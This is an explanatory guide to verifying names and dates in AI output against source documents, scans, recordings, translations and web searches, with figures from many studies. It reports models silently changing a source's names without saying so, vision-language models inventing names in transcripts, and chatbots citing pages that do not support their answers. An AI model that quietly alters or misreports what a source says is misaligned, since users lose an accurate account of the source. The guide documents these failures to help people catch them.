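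Results varied widely between the methods behind these averages, and both models are small. Methods that use internal states detected persistent errors better than recoverable ones, while methods that rely on the model's stated confidence were worst at detecting persistent errors. This supports using probes where they are available.

### Which errors need outside evidence

Correcting persistent errors requires outside evidence, because the model doesn't give the right answer however the prompt is reworded. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 4% of the persistent ones.

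Rewording a question can in principle fix a recoverable error without any source, but a checker who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which of several conflicting answers to believe. The right one is often in the minority. If ten rewordings give 1963 seven times and 1962 three times, the checker should look up the date rather than accept the majority answer. Even if all ten give 1963, the date may be wrong, so the checker should still look it up if it's important. The signals are useful for deciding what to look up first.

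Outside evidence doesn't always help either. Only the methods that supplied external knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, and even they corrected only about 20%. These were automatic methods working with small models, so a person with a good source should do better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on whether the added material contains the fact the model lacks. For example, the byline of the 1953 paper shows who proposed the double helix, but a general history of DNA research may mention Wilkins many times without making that clear.

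## Checking names and dates against the source document

When a model has summarised, transcribed, translated or corrected a document, or written a report from data, the checker already has the source to compare with the output. Names and dates in the output should match the source, even if the source is wrong. Comparing them can be hard because the two texts may differ in wording, spelling or alphabet.

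### Matching entities and checking their roles

A person or a program can make the comparison in five steps:

1. List every name, date, place and number in the source and in the output.
2. Normalise them, so that "25/4/1953" and "April 25, 1953" become the same date, and "F. Crick" and "Francis Crick" the same person.
3. Align the lists by looking for a partner in the source for each entity in the output.
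4. Flag every output entity without a partner. In a transcript or translation, also flag any source entity that is missing from the output.
5. For each aligned pair, check that the entity has the same role in both texts.

The second step takes some judgement, because "3/4/1953" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, and a rule that matches surnames and initials can treat a father and son as the same person.

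The fifth step is the easiest to leave out. Suppose a source reads:

> Francis Crick joined the Cavendish Laboratory in 1949. James Watson arrived there in 1951.

A model summarises it like this:

> James Watson joined the Cavendish Laboratory in 1949, and Francis Crick arrived there in 1951.

All five entities in the summary appear exactly as written in the source, so a program that only matches strings flags nothing. The checker finds the error by pairing each person with a year. The source pairs Crick with 1949 and Watson with 1951, and the summary swaps the two years. Maurice Wilkins would also pass a string match against the 1953 paper, but he appears there in the acknowledgements, not as an author, which the checker finds only at the fifth step.

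Entity-overlap measures, which researchers use to score large numbers of outputs, stop at the fourth step. Lamelas (2026), in *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, counts an entity as hallucinated if it appears in the output but not in the input. The score for N outputs is

> rate = 100 × (H<sub>1</sub> + H<sub>2</sub> + … + H<sub>N</sub>) / N

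where H is 1 for an output with at least one such entity and 0 otherwise. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 added new names far less often than small models that Lamelas had trained for the two tasks. The measure is cheap, but it gives the swapped summary above a perfect score of 0. It also counts an output with five wrong names the same as an output with one, and it can penalise a correct output that writes "IBM" for "International Business Machines".

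### Right names in the wrong relation

Errors that leave every name intact are common enough to justify the fifth step. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Each fact had the form "subject | relation | object". Another model, Kimi K3, scored the sentences and labelled their errors.

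Kimi K3, the first judge model, found a wrong entity in 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs from the two largest models and 2.1% to 4.7% of outputs from the three smallest. It found a reversed relation in 0.4% to 0.8% of outputs from the largest models and 2.6% to 2.9% from the smallest, and some other wrong relation between the right entities in 0.7% to 1.3% and 4.1% to 6.1%, respectively. The rates varied with whether the model being tested had taken the facts to be true, false or fictional. The labels are approximate because a second judge model often labelled errors differently, but an overlap measure would probably miss at least as many errors as it caught.

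In one reversed relation, the input stated that Ferdinand d'Este voiced a character called Rákosníček, and Gemma 4 E2B wrote that Rákosníček voiced Ferdinand d'Este. (The fact was deliberately false, but the model's task was to report it.)

A program that matches names too loosely can also miss a wrong entity. Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, was given the fact that "Slovensko", the Slovak name for Slovakia, has 15 ministries, and wrote in English that Slovenia has 15 ministries. "Slovensko" shares its first six letters with "Slovenia" but only four with "Slovakia", so a program that pairs names by spelling would match it to Slovenia and miss the error. A table of country names in both languages avoids this.

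### When the model corrects the source

Around 2020, researchers studying automatic summaries found that models often invented or distorted names. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, studied the opposite error, in which a model silently corrects a wrong name in the source. If a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher and the summary calls him Chinese, the teacher doesn't learn about the mistake. A lawyer summarising a witness statement would have the same problem. The corrected name would pass a check against the web or a database, so only a comparison with the source can reveal the change.

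Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts with marked entities and planted wrong ones in two ways. The first adds random noise to an embedding, the vector that represents an entity's meaning inside a model:

> v′ = v + α·δ

Here v is the embedding of the original entity, δ is random noise, and α, usually 0.1, sets its strength. The program then picks the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest in direction to v′, so "Einstein" might become "Bohr". For the second method, the researchers asked a model such as GPT-4o for a replacement of the same type and similar length that was not a synonym, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

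Eight models then summarised or rephrased the altered texts. The researchers counted a silent correction when the output contained the original entity and not the planted one. The table shows silent corrections as a share of all planted entities.

| Model | Summaries, noise | Summaries, chosen by a model | Rephrasing, noise | Rephrasing, chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
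| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 2.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

These rates look low partly because summaries leave out most entities. GPT-4o's summaries mentioned only 17% of the entities that the noise method had replaced, whether by the original name or the replacement. In about a third of those cases, GPT-4o had restored the original without saying so, compared with about a tenth when a model had chosen the replacement. The noise method replaces even a long name with a single word, so GPT-4o may have treated some of the replacements as mistakes to correct.

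Larger models generally made more silent corrections, presumably because they have stored more of the facts. GPT-4o had a higher rate than GPT-4o-mini in every column, and Llama 8B a higher rate than Llama 1B. However, o4-mini, a small model trained to reason, had the highest rates in summaries. Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as more robust, but only o1 fits that description, and it also left out more of the planted entities than any other model when rephrasing.

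The researchers also asked questions about the altered texts. When a multiple-choice question offered both the original entity and one chosen by a model, GPT-4o followed the text 67% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B did so 83% of the time.

### Which parts of a document are most at risk

When summarizing, GPT-4o silently corrected 11.8% of the entities with planted noise in the first quarter of a text, 2.4% in the middle half and 1.0% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because models attend more to the beginning, or because Wikipedia articles put their most important information there.

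Much of the difference comes from what summaries include. GPT-4o left out 71% of the planted entities from the first quarter and 95% from the last. When it rephrased the texts instead, the rates for the three parts of the text were much closer together, at 18.0%, 16.6% and 13.7%. Repeated names also matter. With replacements chosen by a model, excluding every entity that appeared more than once cut the first-quarter rate in summaries from 4.4% to 1.7%. Among the remaining entities that those summaries mentioned, the rates were about 7%, 8% and 7%, so position itself seems to matter little.

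Entities central to the subject had the highest rate in summaries, 20.5% with the noise method, because summaries are most likely to mention them. A checker with little time should therefore check the main people, places and dates against the source first.

### How the true name returns

To see how these changes happen, Li and colleagues looked at outputs that contained both the planted entity and the original. They describe three mechanisms:

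- **Error correction.** The source calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the model writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest.
- **Confused references.** The model treats "IBM" and "International Business Machines" as two companies, or mixes up George Washington with the city of Washington.
- **Conflation.** The source mentions a film starring Leonardo DiCaprio and an award for Brad Pitt, and the model writes that both men starred in the film.

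GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each mechanism appeared, from 0 to 5. In its own summaries of texts altered with noise, error correction scored 2.1 and the other two about 1.1. In GPT-4o's summaries, error correction and conflation scored about the same. These are a model's ratings of outputs in which the change is visible, so the mix of mechanisms may be different in silent corrections.

When the researchers told the models to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not their own knowledge, the rate of silent corrections in summaries roughly halved. For GPT-4.1, it fell from over 5% to under 2.5%. The instruction is worth including, but names and dates still need to be compared with the source. Someone who wants an error in the source corrected can ask the model to keep the source's wording and add the correction in brackets.

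### Does it matter whether the model believes the source?

Kochelka and colleagues expected models to make more mistakes with statements they treated as false, but found only a very small effect. They made false versions of their Czech and Slovak facts by substituting other real entities of the same type, and fictional versions by substituting made-up ones. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, the true versions averaged 4.49 and the false ones 4.44. For the largest models, the averages were 4.94 and 4.92.

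The choice of judge mattered more than the truth of the input. The difference was 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, more than three times the difference with Kimi K3. On a separate sample scored by people, DeepSeek matched the human score 48% of the time and Kimi 71%, so Kimi's smaller figure is more credible. Automatic comparison with a source therefore needs testing against human judgement, especially since a judge model can ignore the reference it was given.

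In some outputs, a model did use its stored knowledge instead of the input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born.

The two studies are compatible because their tasks were very different. Li and colleagues gave models whole passages and simply asked for a summary or a rephrasing. Kochelka and colleagues gave models one to nine facts and told them to use nothing else and to preserve every date. That may be why a further instruction to treat false facts as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012, while an instruction to use only the text halved the silent corrections in Li and colleagues' study.

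The Czech and Slovak facts were also relatively obscure, and a model can correct a name only if it has learned the right one. Even the best of the nine models could tell whether a set of facts was true, false or fictional only 54% of the time. A model is therefore probably more likely to silently correct a source's error about a famous fact than one about an obscure fact, even though obscure details are usually the least reliable. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, except that the overshadowed fact is in the source document.

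### Scanned and handwritten documents

When a model transcribes a page, the source is an image. Older programs for optical character recognition (OCR) mainly identify letter shapes, so their mistakes are often easy to spot. Vision-language models, which take an image and write text, also use what usually comes next in a sentence. This can help them read damaged pages, but they can also write a plausible word that isn't on the page.

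Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared vision-language models with older text-recognition programs on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They measured the character error rate (CER), which is the number of letters to insert, delete or change to correct a transcription, divided by the number of letters in the correct text. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.7%. The best of the older programs, DocTR, had 5.7%, and the widely used Tesseract had 11.9%.

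The vision-language models sometimes replaced one person or country with another. In most of these cases, the words in the image were clearly legible. The models also added names to lists that didn't contain them. Their prompt included instructions to preserve dates and numbers and invent nothing. Gardella and colleagues give examples rather than a count, so the frequency of these substitutions is unknown.

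Such errors barely change the character error rate (CER). Changing "Paraguay" to "Uruguay" takes three edits, which raises the CER of a 2,000-character page by 0.15 percentage points. A transcript with a low CER can therefore be wrong about who did what and where. Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates and reference numbers in advance and scoring them separately, which would be a better test.

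Names are a weak point more generally. *CHURRO* (2025) tests models on historical documents in many languages, and the small recurring errors are often in proper names. When a model couldn't read an 18th-century Dutch letter at all, it wrote "This is a letter" in Dutch.

The most reliable remedy is to compare each name and date with the image of the source document. In many substitutions, the original words are legible in the image, so the checker can often tell within seconds whether the text is right. For a list of names, the checker should also count the entries in the text and the image.

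A second transcription system can help locate possible errors. For one unreadable patch of a Uruguayan page, several models wrote different plausible words, so comparing their transcripts would have exposed the guesses. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining an older OCR program with a vision-language model because the two may fail in different places, but they haven't tested this. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) also notes that systems with similar error rates can make different kinds of errors. Two systems can still agree on a wrong name, so matching transcripts still need to be checked against the image.

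Lists of expected names, such as those in a register or an index of the archive, can also help. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) gives the model the place and period of a 15th-century court roll and the letters that are easily confused in its script, such as B and G or S and F. A checker can use the same letters to work out which other names a word in the image could be.

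### Correcting a transcript without the image

Archives hold millions of pages with old, faulty transcripts. A model can often reduce the errors in these transcripts from the text alone, but it may have to guess at a damaged name.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, trained a network to read handwritten Latin court records, then had Gemini Pro 3 correct its transcripts without seeing the images. The corrections reduced the share of wrong words from 17.8% to 11.9%. The researchers also examined the errors in four lines of a difficult case. Nine of the network's ten errors were misspelt or meaningless words that a reader could notice, and the other was a wrong word that fitted the sentence. After Gemini's corrections there were four errors, but three were misleading. In one of these, Gemini had changed a word that the network had read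 correctly and that was especially clear in the manuscript.

The sample is only four lines, and none of the misleading errors were in names. But correction can make a wrong name misleading in the same way, because it removes the garbled letters that would have prompted a reader to check the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the uncorrected transcript next to the corrected one. A checker can then list every name the correction changed and check only those against the image.

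Larger tests have given mixed results on whether such correction helps overall. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 740 passages in English, French and German. The best system, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, cut the character error rate from 2.3% to 0.5%. Its developers had trained it on historical documents and examples of faulty transcripts.

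By contrast, *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that correction by a language model made every transcription system worse overall. The models wrongly modernised historical names and Latin terms, for example changing "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". The results disagree partly because this evaluation counted every difference from the original, while the contest, which aimed to make archives searchable, ignored capital letters and punctuation.

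Correction helps least when a transcript is already good. On the cleanest set in the contest, the best system reduced errors only from 0.40% to 0.29%. One system without special training improved many more French passages than it damaged, but still raised the overall error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%.

The winning system also had a model check each correction for invented, missing or needlessly changed text, and retried up to three times. This reduced the share of outputs that the checking model flagged from 42% to 6%, but the model could have missed a plausible wrong name. The contest also didn't score names separately.

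*Lighthouse* (2026), a digital assistant for civil rights archives, kept the 2018 transcripts of 19,504 documents despite their many errors, because its developers decided that losing some information was better than adding false claims to the historical record.

### Speech

The source for a transcript of an interview or meeting is a recording, and a name can sound right but still be wrong. "Stephen" and "Steven" usually sound the same, and "Crick" can become "Creek" in a noisy room. Nikkei's writers similarly confused Japanese characters that sound the same.

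Time stamps speed up the comparison by letting the checker replay only the seconds around each name, date and number. Dates are worth checking in a separate pass, because "fifteenth" and "fiftieth" are easy to confuse. A second speech recogniser can help identify doubtful passages, as a second OCR system can for a scan.

A list of participants, places and organisations, for example from an agenda, helps with spelling, but a program that favours the listed names may write one of them when the speaker mentioned somebody else with a similar name. The recording can show whether the speaker said "Crick" or "Creek", but confirming the spelling of a name like "Steven" requires checking a written record or asking the person.

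### Translation

A translated name may be in a different alphabet from the original, so a program can't check it just by matching strings. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a small model to read a Sinhala sentence and its English translation and flag the wrong English words. They planted errors in correct translations, for example by swapping an entity for another of the same type, changing a number, or exchanging the subject and object of a verb.

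The detector's F1 score was 0.93 on changed numbers, 0.92 on swapped entities and 0.80 on exchanged roles, the lowest of the five error types. When "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager", every word still matches a word in the Sinhala sentence. So even a detector that has learned to compare two languages has the most trouble with the fifth step.

The researchers also tested whether the detector used the source. Its AUC across whole sentences was 0.97, but fell to 0.54 when they paired each translation with the wrong Sinhala sentence, and to 0.51, close to guessing, when they removed the Sinhala. A score that only compared the overall meaning of the two sentences had an AUC of 0.88.

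These figures are probably too optimistic for real translations. Half the test sentences contained planted errors, and the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct ones, so in a translation with few errors, most of its flags could be false alarms. It also tends to flag correct synonyms. On real output from eight translation systems, it flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 sentences, but nobody checked how many of those flags were right.

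A glossary that lists each name in both languages makes the comparison easier and keeps the spelling consistent. It also lets a checker who can't read the source language confirm many names. The same checker can compare dates and numbers directly if both languages use the same digits, but checking who did what to whom requires someone who can read both languages.

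## Checking names and dates by web search

When there is no source document, or the document may be wrong, the checker has to compare the text with other published sources. A web search can expose errors that a model repeats however the user words the question, because the evidence comes from outside the model. But it can also seem to confirm a wrong name if the checker searches for the wrong thing.

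### From a sentence to a verdict

A person, a program or a chatbot with web access can follow the same steps:

1. List what needs checking, either single entities such as "1963" or whole claims such as "Watson received a Nobel Prize in 1963".
2. Make each item understandable on its own. "They received a Nobel Prize for it in 1963" becomes "James Watson and Maurice Wilkins received a Nobel Prize for the double-helix model of DNA in 1963".
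3. Search for the fact in question, with enough detail to exclude people and events with similar names.
4. Open the pages and find the passage that settles the matter.
5. Label the item supported, contradicted or undecided, and keep the page's address and the passage.

Many items remain undecided after a web search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media. The annotators had about nine web pages per claim, and only two claims had none, but 29% remained undecided. Some of the undecided claims are surely true, so a checker who treats them all as errors will wrongly flag many true ones.

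### Two ways to search for Wilkins

Suppose someone checks the DNA example by searching for "James Watson Maurice Wilkins DNA Nature 1953". Many pages contain all of these words, and a result such as "Watson, Crick and Wilkins shared the Nobel Prize for their work on DNA" can be mistaken for confirmation. That result is accurate, but it doesn't show who proposed the model, which is the claim being checked.

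The checker should instead ask, "Who wrote the 1953 Nature paper that proposed the double-helix model?" The paper's byline lists Watson and Crick, which contradicts the claim about Wilkins. A slightly broader question, such as who published on the structure of DNA in Nature in April 1953, would not rule out Wilkins, because he had his own paper in the same issue.

The year is easier to check, because any reliable answer to "In what year did James Watson receive a Nobel Prize?" gives 1962. But the checker should settle the name first. If a program has already replaced "they" in the second sentence with "Watson and Wilkins" instead of "Watson and Crick", it will label the sentence supported as long as the year is right.

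### Checking spans or checking claims

In a span check, the checker judges whether each name or date is correct where it appears in the text. A flag on "1963" shows an editor exactly what to change. But the span doesn't include how the name or date relates to anything else, so a hurried checker may confirm that Wilkins existed without checking what the text says about Wilkins.

Checking claims starts with rewriting the text as short statements of one fact each. The statement "Maurice Wilkins proposed the double-helix model" keeps the relation between the person and the model, and is plainly false. But it no longer matches the original wording, so someone has to work out which words to change in the text. The rewriting can also introduce errors.

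These errors seem to be uncommon. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a system for checking answers about animal health, examined 120 passages after a model had split them into claims, and found faults in 11. In five of these the meaning had shifted slightly, and in two the model had left in a word such as "it" without making clear what it referred to. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims. One misrepresented the original text, and 13 were hard to interpret without it.

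When a text is split into separate claims for checking, even a slight change in meaning can matter for a date, as when "by 1953" becomes "in 1953". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed results for splitting and no criterion that guarantees the claims are true whenever the original text is.

For each span, a checker can write a question that leaves out the name or date but keeps the place and the relation, as in chain-of-verification. This takes more time than checking whether a name exists, but it shows that Wilkins is the wrong name.

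### An audit of a searching model

Obeso and colleagues used a span checker to label the text they trained their probes on. They gave each answer to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model with web search, and told it to copy out the shortest span for every person, organisation, place, date, quantity and citation. Claude then searched for evidence and labelled each span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as errors.

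Their instructions required an entity to be right in its sentence, not just real, so "Maurice Wilkins" should count as an error. The same instructions told Claude to ignore small technicalities and look for things the writer had clearly made up. That could let through a year that is off by one, so someone who cares about exact dates should leave out the instruction to ignore technicalities.

Claude didn't always keep to short spans. When the error was in a relation, it tended to mark a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". About one span in ten was longer than 13 tokens.

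Claude also sometimes labelled text that wasn't in the answer. In one example, it objected to the sum that Accel Partners had supposedly invested in Facebook, though the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. The researchers therefore discarded every span they could not match to the original text. This rule is easy to program and worth copying, but it doesn't catch wrong labels on real spans.

To audit the method, the researchers took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had a model rephrase them as dialogue, so that Claude could not recognise the wording. They then had a model plant 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. In a separate sample of 50 spans from real answers, a person who did their own searches agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time. With so few spans, the true rate of agreement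 could be between about 71% and 92%.

Whenever Claude extracted a span that contained a planted error, it labelled the span as wrong or unverifiable. It missed the other 175 errors because it never extracted them. Listing the names and dates beforehand, by hand or with a separate program, might therefore catch many of these errors, though the researchers didn't test this.

At these rates, a text with 100 entities, 10 of them wrong, would give roughly these results:

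| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entities | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right entities | 14 | 76 | 90 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 22 flags, or about 36%, are justified, so replacing every flagged name would introduce more errors than it fixed. Looking up the 22 flags by hand would leave two errors among the 100 entities and take about a fifth of the work of checking them all.

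Results may well be worse on real text than in the audit, because facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to look up. But newer Claude models may do better than Claude Sonnet 4.

### FActScore and SAFE

Claim-by-claim checking of model output largely goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people and found that one sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average. In 40% of the sentences, some of these facts had support and others didn't, so a single verdict per sentence would have hidden the difference. They split each biography into claims and calculated

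> FActScore = claims that the source supports / all claims

The source was Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% and the search-based chatbot Perplexity 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure. People did this first round of checking, at about $4 per biography. The researchers then built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether they support the claim.

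A check against one Wikipedia page marks true claims as errors when the page doesn't mention them. The page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't give the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, for example, but the page about the film does. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead. It makes each claim self-contained and discards those that seem irrelevant to the question. By default, it runs five searches for each remaining claim before a model judges it.

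Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, combined the two approaches in a method called BAFE. It looks at a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for claims that the page doesn't support. They compared the three methods on 786 claims from biographies, which three people with full access to the internet had also checked:

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Time per text |
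|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

BAFE was more accurate than SAFE and used far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues explain that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates, and that search snippets can mislead the model because they lack the context an encyclopedia page provides.

Human checking is still much more expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, or about $85 for an average answer with 11 claims. When there isn't time to search for every claim in a long text, the later part is a reasonable place to start. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o got 94.5% of claims right in 100-word biographies but only 90.5% in 500-word ones, apparently because it ran out of facts it had learned well.

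### The newest checkers

A checker's rate of agreement with people can make it look better than it is. If 90% of the claims are true, a program that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. This is the average of the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it flags.

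Their own checker keeps sentences whole where it can. It lists the pairs of entities that a sentence links, such as a discoverer and a discovery. If the pairs form one short chain, a model checks the whole sentence against the search results. Otherwise it checks each pair, and searches again for any pairs the first results leave undecided. The table compares this checker with earlier ones, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the judge. The first two columns show the work per answer on the main test of 380 answers, and the last two are averages over three tests.

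| Checker | Model calls | Searches | Sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96% | 54% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 74% | 65% |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 44% | 59% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 81% | 65% |

ElementCheck's advantage is that it covers more sentences with less work. On sentences for which VeriScore also gave a verdict, the two separated supported from unsupported sentences about equally well, though ElementCheck was better at telling contradicted sentences from undecided ones. SAFE's figure is surprisingly low compared with its 84.5% agreement with people, but the two figures come from different texts and models, and the researchers had to convert SAFE's verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences.

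With the stronger model Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy rose to 70%. This was the best average among the compared checkers that covered most of the sentences, but it is still much closer to guessing than one would expect from the 89% agreement above. A stronger model can also simply be stricter, flagging more supported sentences as well as more unsupported ones. On the main test, GPT-5.1 flagged 80% of the unsupported sentences and 33% of the supported ones, compared with 56% and 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

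### Why more pages don't always help

Wang and colleagues also varied how much evidence the model received and whether it could search again for anything still undecided. The table shows the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o-mini flagged and, in brackets, the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flagged.

| Evidence | One search | With a second, targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 search snippets | 16% (5%) | 52% (11%) |
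| 20 search snippets | 11% (3%) | 43% (9%) |
| Passages from 5 full pages | 9% (7%) | 41% (10%) |

Doubling the number of snippets made the model miss more errors. A longer list of results contains more pages that mention the right names without settling the question, as in the Wilkins search. A second search about the undecided detail more than tripled the number of errors found, but it also produced more false alarms. A person, too, would probably get more from a second, more precise search than from another page of results.

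Newer models have less trouble picking out the right page. Niwa and colleagues gave models the same evidence in different forms and scored them with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Given only the passage that settled each claim, GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.76. Given extracts from up to ten pages, both scored 0.71, and without any evidence they scored 0.56 and 0.59 respectively. Even a good model therefore misjudges many claims when given the deciding passage.

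Four smaller open models had a different weakness. They tended to approve every claim when the prompt also contained the answer it came from. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of the claims as supported when given only the claim and the passage, and 93% when also given the rest of the answer. The two commercial models were much less affected. Giving the checking model a self-contained claim without the surrounding text is still safer, for the same reason that verification questions work best when answered without the draft.

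### Several people with one name

A search can find good support for every claim in a biography that mixes up two people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley, written by the open model Llama 2 13B, in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football coach of the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

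Chiang and Lee change the calculation by first grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. They then find the real person who best fits the group and check all of its claims against that person's page alone. Each Hanley's page supports only part of the biography, so the score now falls below 100%. In another case, a biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him one namesake's school and another's physics degree, and the score fell from 100% to 71%.

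The researchers tested this with names that belonged to 4.6 people on Wikipedia on average. They gave each model five retrieved passages, often about several of these people, and asked for a biography. Annotators then checked 100 biographies per model:

| Model | Claims true of someone with the name | Claims true of the person described |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
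| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

ChatGPT did best because it usually distinguished the people in the passages and wrote a separate biography for each. All three models are old, and current ones probably merge people less often. But the cause remains, because a search for a common name still returns pages about several people.

A checker can avoid confusing people who share a name by adding one identifying detail, such as a birth year, employer or field of work, to every search. The checker should also look for that detail on a page before accepting it. Outside Wikipedia, this can take some investigation. Chiang and Lee suggest looking for links between pages, for example from a professional profile to a personal homepage and from there to a list of publications. Reference databases make this easier by giving each person a separate identifier.

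True claims can also combine into a false sentence even when no shared name is involved. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that explains Tokyo's population by the height of Mount Fuji. Someone who splits a text into claims therefore needs to reread the original sentence at the end.

### Outdated, copied and machine-written pages

A correct page can become outdated before a checker finds it. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, and they attached a date to every label. Attaching dates also helps in ordinary checking, because a checker can't verify "Alice is the head of the company" without knowing when it is supposed to be true. The checker should compare that date with the date of the page. Place matters too. Full Fact found chatbots presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

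Ten pages with the same birth date may have copied it from one another. If so, they amount to one piece of evidence, which may be wrong. Identical phrasing is a good sign of copying. The remedy is to trace the fact to whoever was in a position to know it, such as the journal for an author or the awarding body for a prize. A page can also misreport the source it cites. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that said the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards. The news article it cited didn't support this, and a table elsewhere on Wikipedia listed only one.

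Language models wrote some of the pages that a web search returns, so a wrong name on one site can seem to confirm the same name on another. Someone who searched for one of the invented EFF experts might well have found the article that quoted them. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that false content generated by AI now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, though this is a share of the suspicious material that reaches fact-checkers, not of the whole web.

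Niwa and colleagues dealt with unreliable pages by deciding in advance which sites could count as evidence. Their list has 1,397 domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies, and sites that Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly accepted as references. It leaves out blogs and other sites where it is unclear who is responsible for the content. A checker can similarly list a few trusted sites for the subject before searching, but such a list may omit the only page that mentions an obscure person.

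### Do chatbots with search still get names and dates wrong?

Language models that search the web still get names and dates wrong, although less often than they do without search. In 2023 tests, Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, which searches the web. In a third of them, a single sentence on Wikipedia contradicted a word such as a name, number or date. Perplexity wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but he became one in 2020. It also wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was a league's pitcher of the year, when he was its pitcher of the week.

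Oumi, which makes tools for detecting such errors, tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in early 2026 with the more than 4,000 questions in SimpleQA. About 91% of the summaries contained the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% without search on the verified version of the same test, so searching probably helps a good deal but still leaves errors.

The links under the summaries were less reliable than the answers. Only 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, and that Facebook and Reddit were among the four most common sources. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also can't know whether Gemini used pages it didn't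 cite. Either way, a checker can't treat a link beside a date as evidence until someone has opened the page and found the date there.

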